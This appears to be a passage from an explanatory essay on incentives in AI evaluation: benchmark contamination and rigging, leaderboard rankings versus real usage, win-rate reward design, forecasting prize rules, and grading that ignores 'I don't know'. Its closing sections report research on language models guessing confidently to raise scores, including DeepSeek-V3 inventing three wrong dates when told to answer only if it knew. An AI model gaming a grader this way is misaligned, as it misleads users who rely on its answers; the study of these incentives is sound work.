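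Companies may also compete over which benchmarks are used. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that developers had been competing for small leads on SWE-bench Verified, and that a contaminated test can make OpenAI's rivals look better. OpenAI may therefore have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, even though its criticisms of the test were well founded.

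OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. The best score on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken problems had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass, but most, roughly a quarter of the whole set, had flaws that should make a correct answer fail. To score 80.3%, a model must have passed some of these too, from memory or by correctly guessing unstated requirements.

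Secret tests avoid leaks, but outsiders cannot check the results. Ganhotra lists launches in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor reported results on their own internal benchmarks.

### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

Many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on a task's questions is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate up. The paper calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first, assuming the model scores perfectly on those tasks and its scores on the others stay the same.

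They did this for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table shows the share of tasks needed for the median model.

| How the benchmark combines tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 51% | 50% |
| Average win rate against other models | 78% | 92% |

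An average is easy to rig because a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on others. Suppose a model scores 70 on each of ten tasks and the leader scores 75. The model is 50 points behind in total, so its developer could put it ahead by training it to perfect scores on two tasks, which would add 60 points. If the ranking used win rates instead and the model were second on every task, a perfect score would only move it from second to first on that task, so the developer would need to train on six of the ten.

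These medians describe typical models, many of which are far from the top. Developers of models near the top have more reason to cheat and would need to train on fewer tasks. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for three of the 22 models (14%), including the existing leader, to rank first under average scores, but only for the leader (5%) under win rates. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are about 1% (roughly 44 models) under average scores and 0.5% (roughly 22) under win rates.

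Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort under win rates is computationally hard in the worst case. But standard software found exact answers for both benchmarks, so this difficulty offers little protection. Another drawback of win rates is that a model's result depends on which other models are in the ranking. Partly for this reason, Stanford's HELM project switched from win rates to average scores for one of its leaderboards in 2025.

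The study deliberately makes rigging easier than it is in practice, where leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can harm performance on other tasks. It also measures only how many subjects a developer must train on to come first. Under winner-take-all, a developer who would need to train on 45 subjects may decide not to train on any. If rewards rose with the average score, each subject would add to the developer's reward, and the number needed for first place would no longer deter anyone.

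### Whether the older findings hold for language models

Moritz Hardt co-authored the Ladder, the Kaggle audit and the study of training on the test task, which together provide evidence on both sides. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. Hardt argues that benchmarks worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't. When researchers retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the ranking was the same.

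Hardt thinks language models have weakened this defence. ImageNet's competitors trained on the same images, but language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. A worse model may therefore score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking also makes the order less stable, and adding weak models can change which strong model comes first. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summed up Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable" in October 2026.

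The Kaggle audit could not have detected the leak in SWE-bench Verified. It compared scores on two parts of the same test, and a model that had seen the answers to both would score too high on both, leaving no gap to reveal the leak. The finding that repeated submissions do little harm to a large hidden test may well still hold, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Stable rankings now seem to depend on preparing models equally for the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that doing so makes rankings from different benchmarks agree more closely.

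*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) also argues that generative AI has broken traditional benchmarking, and recommends competitions as the model for evaluating AI. Such contests can reward first place far more than lower places. If the organisers write new questions and reveal them only at the end, developers can't train on them in advance, however much first place is worth.

New questions are of little use, though, if nobody can mark the answers. Hardt warns that models are beginning to surpass the people who evaluate them, and that models acting as judges favour themselves. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using some human-checked answers. But when a new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of checked answers would.

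## What a high rank earns, and whether models grow alike

The organiser of a cash contest decides in advance what each place pays. Metaculus splits its prize pools among many forecasters, and some of the Kaggle contests that Qiu and colleagues studied had more than three prizes. A public AI leaderboard has no set payouts, so researchers need data to find out how much more first place earns than second.

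### Evidence on money

Much of the worry about leaderboards comes from the idea that a developer may gain only by moving up the ranking. A 2020 paper by Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky makes this argument, and Donahue and Raghavan (2026) cite it in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*.

Direct evidence on what a rank earns is scarce. The survey Ganhotra cites shows that companies consult benchmark scores when choosing a model, but not that they always buy the leader. Raman and colleagues write that leaderboards can influence how developers build models, citing a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026).

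*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, reports that investors had valued LMArena at $1.7 billion by January 2026, a few months after it became a company. That is the value of the ranking business, and leading its leaderboard could be worth much more or much less to a developer.

A good test would compare models with the same score but different ranks, like Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder in November 2026. If the higher-ranked model in such pairs usually gained many more customers, that would suggest that rank itself attracts them. One pair wouldn't be enough, because the models also differ in price and in how well known their makers are.

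### Where users send their requests

The best available data are about usage. Raman and colleagues compared Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. The traffic data cover 408 models over 620 days, from January 2025 to September 2026, and count tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

Arena's ratings have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. These are averages over eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Some of the change may reflect a larger field, since the 10th-best of 400 models tends to be closer to the top than the 10th-best of 100. Companies that release several similar models would also narrow the gaps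 by filling the top places. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4.

On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens. This estimate is conservative because Raman and colleagues could match only 213 of the 408 models to an Arena rating, and they counted all the other models' tokens as falling outside the 150 points. The matched models handled an average of 77% of each month's tokens, so roughly nine-tenths of the matched models' tokens went to those within 150 points of the leader.

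A model 150 points behind the leader would lose about 70% of head-to-head votes against it, so the band includes models that are clearly worse. The band is also crowded, since the 20th-ranked model was only about 56 points behind when Hays and colleagues wrote. The 70% usage figure therefore shows that users mostly avoid models far from the top, but not how they divide their requests among the models close to it.

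For that, Raman and colleagues calculated the effective number of developers in use:

1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

where s_i is developer i's share of the tokens. Four developers with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one of them has 70% and the others have 10% each, the number is only 1.9. From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number rose by a factor of 2.7 for developers and 2.4 for models.

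If only the top-ranked developer attracted users, the number would stay close to 1. The rise therefore suggests a flatter reward than winner-take-all. It doesn't show that the reward has become flatter over time, because usage also spreads out when models become more alike in quality. Suppose two developers share all the usage according to the share formula, and the gap between their ratings falls from 100 points to 40:

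| How usage responds to quality | Effective number, 100 points apart | Effective number, 40 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (r = 1) | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Steeper (r = 5) | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| Winner-take-all | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the weaker developer's share rises from 5% to 24% even though users respond to quality exactly as before. So the data are evidence against pure winner-take-all but fit many other rules, including fairly steep ones.

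Usage can also look evenly spread when each part of the market has a single winner. If programmers all use one company's model, novelists another's and translators a third's, the effective number may be close to 3, but a company that comes second in any of these groups earns nothing from that group. Hays and colleagues assume this kind of market.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's figures don't include people who use a company's own chatbot app, or businesses that buy directly from a developer. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their requests over more companies than most people do. Some of the traffic comes from tools that pick a model automatically.

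A developer's share of tokens also differs from its share of income. A developer with 10% of the tokens earns more at $10 per million than a developer with 90% earns at $1 per million. If the best models cost the most, income could be much more concentrated than usage. These data also don't cover investment or publicity, where ranking first may matter more than it does to a programmer comparing prices.

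Even a close match between rating and usage wouldn't show that people chose a model because of its rating. They may have tried the models and preferred the good ones without looking at Arena. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of the patterns they found.

### How win rate can reward copying

More developers give users more choice only if their models differ. Anyone who can switch between models benefits when one is excellent at coding and another at legal work. LMArena's Max system draws on several models, and Donahue and Raghavan report that it had a higher rating than any single model.

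In their theory, each model has a value v on each task. Users tend to pick the most valuable model for a task but make mistakes, especially between models of similar value. The chance that they pick a model follows the share formula, with exp(v) as performance and 1/β as r, where β measures how noisy the choice is. A model's win rate is this chance averaged over all tasks, so paying developers by win rate is a proportional reward when β = 1.

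Donahue and Raghavan instead propose rewarding models by *weighted win rate*, the chance that users pick a model multiplied by the value of its answer.

In an example of theirs, there are two tasks, β is 1, and the existing model is worth 5 on each task. A new developer has 12 units of value to divide between the tasks. Their definitions give these averages over the two tasks:

| | New model worth 6 on each task | New model worth 12 on one task and 0 on the other |
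|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 73% | 50% |
| Weighted win rate | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Value that users receive | 5.7 | 8.5 |

A developer rewarded by win rate should build the model worth 6 on each task. A specialised model would already win more than 99% of the time on its best task, so most of its value there would earn no extra reward. Users would be better off with the specialised model, because they can keep using the old model for the other task. Weighted win rate also favours the specialised model, because it keeps rewarding quality after a model has won nearly every comparison.

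The incentive to copy is clearer if the existing model is worth 7 on one task and 3 on the other. A new developer with 12 units then maximises its win rate by building a model worth 8 and 4, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as its rival but is one unit better on each task. Users receive 5.7 on average. Under weighted win rate, the developer should put all 12 units into the task where the rival is weak, and users receive 9.5.

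Weaker developers may specialise anyway. A developer with only 8 units of value, facing a rival with 5 on each task, wins 27% of the time if it splits them evenly and 48% if it puts them all into one task. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a developer with enough value to distribute should aim for the same win rate on every task. Copying therefore mainly tempts developers strong enough to match their rivals on every task.

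Separate winner-take-all prizes for each task wouldn't necessarily help. If the better model on each task always won that task's prize, a developer with 12 units could win both with a model worth 6 on each task, so it would still spread its value evenly. A developer with 8 units could win only one prize and would specialise, as it does under win rate.

### When two developers improve existing models

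The same problem arises when companies update models they already have. With only two developers, each percentage point of win rate one gains is a point the other loses. A small improvement on a given task is therefore worth the same to either developer, so both prefer to work on the task where users' choices are most evenly split.

Suppose model A is worth 6 on coding and 4 on writing, while model B is worth 4 on coding and 5 on writing. Under win rate, both developers should improve their models' writing, where the gap is smaller. If each adds 0.1 there, users' total value from the two tasks rises by 0.10. Under weighted win rate, A's developer should improve coding and B's should improve writing, and users gain about 0.20.

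Weighted win rate can also serve users worse than win rate. Donahue and Raghavan give a case in which model A is worth 74.3 on one task and 16.45 on another, and model B is worth slightly less on both. If each developer adds one small unit of value, users gain about 0.96 units under weighted win rate and 1.00 under win rate.

The loss occurs because users sometimes pick the worse model. If one model is worth 5 and another is worth 1, users rarely pick the worse one, so they receive 4.93 on average. If the worse model improves to 4, users pick it 27% of the time and their average falls to 4.73. Donahue and Raghavan prove that, with two developers, weighted win rate does worse than win rate only when one developer is so far behind on both tasks that improving its model on either would harm users.

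### Simulations with benchmark scores

They tested the idea on real models using MT-Bench-101, which scores models out of 10 on 13 kinds of conversational task. They treated the three weakest models as the existing market and let a new developer divide 120 points among the tasks. To maximise win rate, the developer's model would score 10 on seven tasks and between 6.06 and 9.88 on the other six. To maximise weighted win rate, it would score 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the remaining one.

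Users would gain more in total under weighted win rate, since they could still use an older model for the neglected task. But a model with perfect scores on 12 of 13 tasks is still a generalist, so this is specialisation only in a weak sense.

Donahue and Raghavan also took pairs of models from the benchmark and calculated which tasks each developer would try to improve on. For every pair, users did at least as well under weighted win rate as under win rate. When the two models weren't specialised enough to begin with, the two rewards led to the same choices.

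The simulations exclude GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which beat the other models on most tasks. When one model is best at nearly everything, users have little reason to mix models and variety matters less. The simulations use real scores but hypothetical developer responses, so the results show what each reward would encourage if developers behaved as the theory assumes.

To run such a scheme, an arena would have to ask users to rate answers, for example from 1 to 10, as well as choose between them. Donahue and Raghavan note that people often rate inaccurately. They add that specialisation may not suit users who can consider only a few models. Someone who pays for a single subscription would rather have the model worth 6 on both tasks than the one worth 12 on one task and 0 on the other.

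### Whether developers are becoming alike

In Donahue and Raghavan's analysis, a new developer can move value freely from one task to another. Real companies have different staff, data and experience, and may find some skills much easier to improve than others. Raman and colleagues include such differences in their game, and developers paid by win rate can then specialise.

In one example, there are two categories of equal weight, and investment costs 1/18 per unit. An investment of x raises a developer's ability by ln(1 + x) in its strong category and by a quarter as much in its weak one. The developers have opposite strengths. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its strong category and nothing in its weak one. By the same calculation, this would remain an equilibrium as long as investment in the weak category was at most half as productive as in the strong one. If the developers had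 identical abilities to improve, there would be an equilibrium in which they built identical models.

Raman and colleagues examined the Arena scores of each developer's highest-rated model at each date, across the eight categories. From each score, they subtracted the developer's overall level and the category's average. The remainder shows what a developer is unusually good or bad at for its overall level, so a developer with a relative weakness in mathematics can still be better at it than most rivals.

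Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. For example, Cohere did consistently better in creative writing than its overall level would suggest, and Anthropic did consistently worse on requests in English. If the sides were random each quarter, it would be surprising for even one combination to stay on the same side throughout. But the quarters aren't fully independent, because a company's best model may stay the same for more than one quarter.

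Across all pairs of developers, the models' profiles of strengths and weaknesses were about as similar as when Raman and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so developers haven't settled on one common profile. Some developers still resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests.

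Companies also tend to repair their weaknesses. Raman and colleagues studied 106 cases in which one of 12 developers got a new top model. For every additional 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new model improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category. Measurement error alone can produce such a pattern, because a developer will seem to improve in a category where its old model was unlucky if the new one has average luck. But a test with random halves of the same votes suggested that this would account for only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

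Suppose a developer is 40 points behind in coding and 10 behind in creative writing. Its next top model would be expected to gain 14.4 points more in coding than in creative writing, which would cut the difference between the two gaps from 30 points to 15.6 if rivals' scores did not change. The estimate accounts for each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category, so a developer can remain stronger in some categories despite this catching up.

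Raman and colleagues conclude that models can become equally competitive without becoming interchangeable. Their data only partly contradict Donahue and Raghavan's theory. The lasting differences count against it, but a developer that works hardest where it is furthest behind is doing roughly what the theory predicts under win rate. The gap between each developer's strengths and weaknesses also grew at first but has since shrunk. Companies have reasons other than leaderboards to fix weak spots, such as customer complaints, so it is unclear whether win rate is responsible.

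### Rankings for users who disagree

A single ranking can also discourage variety by hiding models that a minority of users love. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, A to F, which 60% of users prefer in alphabetical order and the other 40% in reverse. The model earlier in the alphabet wins every comparison 60–40, so Arena's method ranks the models from A to F. A user from the minority who tries the top three gets their three least favourite.

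An arena can't detect this problem from separate votes. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second group of users who would produce the same result as the first in every comparison, but whose favourites are all A, B or C, so the same top three would suit everyone in it. To tell the two groups apart, an arena needs the same person's votes on several pairs.

They propose that rankings should satisfy a condition called *local stability*. For every top-k list, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. In the example, 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, which is above the one-third limit for a top-three list. Moving F up to third place solves this. If only 30% of users had this preference, F could rank fourth but no lower, because the limit for a top-four list is 25%.

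Haghtalab and colleagues found that Arena's current method can break this condition in simulations based on Arena data. They designed a method that does much better, but it requires each user to compare more pairs, and the number grows roughly in line with k. Its proven guarantee is also weak. For a single list of k models, the guarantee allows at least 16 times the ideal limit, so it rules out nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. The method did better than this in the experiments.

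Arena could instead publish more rankings for particular uses. Haghtalab and colleagues cite a 2025 system called Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which produces a separate ranking for each request. But a single ranking that satisfies local stability doesn't require anyone to identify the groups of users in advance.

A developer could then rank highly by serving a large minority well, even if most users disliked its model. But local stability does not restrict first place, because the limit for a list of one is 100%. Local stability would therefore encourage variety only to the extent that developers also profit from second, third and fourth place, which they appear to do, based on OpenRouter's usage data.

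## Scoring answers and forecasts: when winning and truthful reporting part

Some tests ask for a probability instead of an answer. A human or AI forecaster might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, and the organiser scores that number when the day is over. A good scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report exactly what they believe. A prize for the best score can remove that reason, because the forecast most likely to win may differ from the honest one.

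### One point of exaggeration

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief. A widely used example is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event is 70% likely. The table compares three reports that one of them could make. The last column assumes that the other forecaster reports 70%, that whoever scores better wins the whole prize, and that a coin flip settles a tie.

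| Report | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 71% | 0.0841 | 0.5041 | 0.2101 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

Exaggerating by one point adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss, but it raises the chance of the prize from 50% to 70%. The other forecaster can then report 72% for the same reason. Whoever reports the higher probability wins 70% of the time, so in equilibrium both report 100%. Each still wins half the time, as if both had been honest, but the organiser no longer learns that they had doubts.

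Less confident forecasters can gain even more by exaggerating. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. Reporting more than 90% would raise the first forecaster's own estimate of winning to 80%.

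Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. A small bonus for winning can be enough. Suppose a sponsor deducts $1,000 times the Brier loss from a forecaster's fee. In the example above, reporting 71% then costs the forecaster 10 cents on average, so any bonus over 50 cents makes the exaggeration worthwhile. The threshold is this low because the forecaster knows exactly what the rival will report.

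A forecaster with several rivals can improve their chance of winning just by giving a different forecast, since ranking rewards variance. Suppose eleven forecasters agree that each of 100 independent questions has a 70% chance of a "yes". If all report honestly, they tie and each has a 9% chance of the prize. If one instead reports 71% on every question, that forecaster wins whenever at least 71 answers are "yes", which happens 46% of the time. Reporting 69% on every question would win 45% of the time.

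Some competitors plan this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict a US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled the games and what the other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This shows that he optimised for the prize, but not that his forecasts were more extreme than honest ones.

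Exaggeration may even help an organiser who averages the forecasts. In a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, a simple average is more accurate when forecasts are strategic than when they are honest, probably because honest forecasters all rely on the same public information and the average gives that information too much weight. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages and can use honest reports.

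### Dividing the pot by score

A proportional split rewards every improvement in score, but it doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose each of the same two forecasters scores 1 minus the Brier loss. If both report 70%, each scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. An extra hundredth of a point earns a larger share of the pot when both scores are low. A forecaster can therefore expect a larger share by reporting slightly less than 70%, which raises the score in the unlikely case and lowers it in the likely one.

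Against a rival who reports 70%, the forecaster's best report is about 62.5%, which raises their expected share from 50% to 50.3%. Proportional sharing therefore leads to understatement here, whereas winner-take-all leads to exaggeration, but the gain from misreporting is 0.3 percentage points under proportional sharing, compared with 20 under winner-take-all.

The gain can be larger. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster believes an event is 50% likely and knows the rival will report 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0 and the forecaster receives the whole reward with any score above 0. The forecaster's report therefore affects its share only if the event happens, so it should report a high number. Reporting 80% instead of 50% raises its expected share from 71% to 74%.

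Paying a fixed amount per point of a proper score avoids both problems. Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers still have good reasons to prefer a single prize, which attracts more publicity and is cheaper to administer. They doubt that Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings would have drawn as much media attention without its $1 million prize.

### Competitions that keep honesty optimal

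A contest can reward relative performance without encouraging dishonesty. Under the rule Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so subtracting them doesn't affect which report is best. Dividing by the total score does affect which report is best, because the total includes the forecaster's own score and varies with the outcome.

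Witkowski and colleagues use the same idea to award a single prize by lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 100%. In the 70% example, two honest forecasters each have a 50% chance. If one reports 100% instead, that forecaster's chance is 54.5% if the event happens and 24.5% if it doesn't. That is 45.5% on average, so exaggerating now lowers the chance of winning.

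A competition for a single prize needs some randomness to make honesty strictly the best choice. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports are fixed. Without randomness, a forecaster's report wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many possible reports but only four possible results, some false reports must do exactly as well as the true one.

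A sponsor can divide the money according to this formula instead of holding a lottery. In 2008, Lambert and colleagues studied rules for forecasters who stake money on their predictions. They proved that when stakes are equal, every rule that rewards truthful reporting and meets certain other conditions pays each forecaster an equal share plus the difference between their own score and the others' average. The conditions include treating all forecasters alike and paying out exactly the amount staked.

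Lambert and colleagues also suggested rules that use some entrants' forecasts to decide how strongly to score the others. Witkowski and colleagues show that these rules can reward untruthful forecasts if forecasters have information about each other's forecasts. In their example, an expert who believes an event is 80% likely does best by reporting 84%. The expert's three less accurate rivals tend to give higher forecasts when the event is going to happen, and the rule gives the expert's score more weight when the rivals' forecasts are higher. The lottery formula doesn't have this weakness.

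But it rewards skill only slightly. The difference in scores can't exceed 1, so with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Among 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance, however badly the others do. That gives forecasters little reason to work hard.

Witkowski and colleagues suggest rewarding accuracy more by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as forecasters regard the questions as unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

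An honest forecaster may need many questions to win reliably. Suppose one competes with a forecaster who always reports 100%, and every event has a 70% chance of happening. The honest forecaster wins the prize about 82% of the time with 100 questions and 99.8% with 1,000. If the prize went to the best total score instead, the honest forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time with only 100 questions, but forecasters would again have an incentive to exaggerate.

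### Prizes for forecasting bots

These problems also apply to tournaments for AI forecasters. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the site's bot tournaments offer $175,000 in prizes a year. Each main tournament lasts four months, and a smaller one with a $1,000 pool takes place every two weeks. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* covers 111 bots from outside developers and 65 of the site's own. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one bot that can win prizes, which makes it harder to enter many copies and hope one gets lucky.

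The page for that tournament doesn't give a payment formula. Presumably the site's usual rule applies, which divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score and pays nothing for a negative total. Metaculus' *New tournament scoring* explains that the site rejected shares proportional to the total itself because they would have given every forecaster a very small part of the pool.

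The Peer score has the form that Kilgour and Gerchak recommend, since it compares a forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's. Honesty would therefore remain optimal if the payment were a linear function of the Peer score. Metaculus correctly tells forecasters that predicting their honest belief will maximise their total score. But it squares that total to calculate prizes and ignores negative totals, so the same forecasts may not maximise the prize.

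For example, a bot whose forecasts always match the others' average has a total of 0 and earns nothing. If its maker shifts the forecasts a little, the bot will sometimes get a positive total and win money, and it loses no money when the total is negative.

Better bots can gain from risk too. Suppose a bot's total is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 50, and riskier forecasts would double the standard deviation but lower the mean to 90. The riskier forecasts would raise the bot's expected prize by roughly 37% under the square rule, but would hardly change it if shares were proportional to positive totals. Squaring the totals lets Metaculus reward top forecasters more, but it also makes gambling more attractive.

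For an early round, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark* lists prizes of $9,658 for first place, $4,477 for second and $3,930 for third. The first prize was about 2.2 times the second. If prizes were proportional to the square of each bot's total score, the winner's total was only about 1.5 times the runner-up's. Two of the top five bots had also finished second and third in the previous round, which suggests that skill played a part, since gambling alone would rarely produce such consistency.

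Sempere and Lawsen criticised Metaculus tournaments, apparently under earlier prize rules, for encouraging forecasters to distort their probabilities and withhold information. Their criticism doesn't establish how often forecasters did so. Metaculus's own bots could help test this, because they presumably aren't designed to win money. If outside bots built on the same language models made more extreme forecasts without being more accurate, that would suggest exaggeration to win the prize. The comparison would be imperfect, because outside developers also give their bots different instructions and search tools.

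### When a wrong answer costs nothing

A similar problem arises on ordinary tests where a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual grading teaches language models to guess. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining.

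They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its guidelines such an answer may score lower than a fair one that contains factual errors.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and declining earns 0, a model with a probability p of being right can expect

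p − L(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only above 75%. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2 in one place, but its own formula gives 3.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Expected score when 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

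Right-or-wrong grading resembles winner-take-all because both can reward a bad result as much as a safer one, so gambling may carry no penalty. But a model's grade on a test depends only on its own answers, and guessing raises its expected score whether or not it has rivals. Right-or-wrong grading is therefore a score-based reward, even though each question is all-or-nothing.

An error penalty that discourages guessing by itself can fail to do so when only first place counts. Suppose a benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 3 for an error, and a model is half a point behind the leader with one question left. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, answering lowers its expected score by 1.4 points, but it is also the model's only chance of finishing first.

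### Telling models the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested their proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The table shows average scores per question without and with this check.

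| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a penalty, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who wanted a high rank would have left it out. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped the models without the check, because they then declined to answer more often.

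But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. This happened even though the question included the scoring rules for declining and for errors. Removing the reward for guessing isn't enough, because a model also has to estimate how likely it is to be right.

Another test compared two OpenAI models. On the ordinary questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it was more cautious, not because it knew less. When the instructions said that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

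### Training on calibrated rewards

These experiments changed the test instructions, not the models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in training. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also had the model state a confidence, q, and used the reward

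c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier loss.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If the penalty is the logarithmic loss, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, even when the model states its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% has a reward of 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

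Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The other tests are six question sets not used in training.

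| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the Brier term was almost as accurate on HotpotQA as the one trained with only the right-or-wrong reward, and much better calibrated. On the other tests, compared with before training, calibration got worse with the right-or-wrong reward and better with the Brier term. This is direct evidence that the reward rule affects the confidence a model reports.

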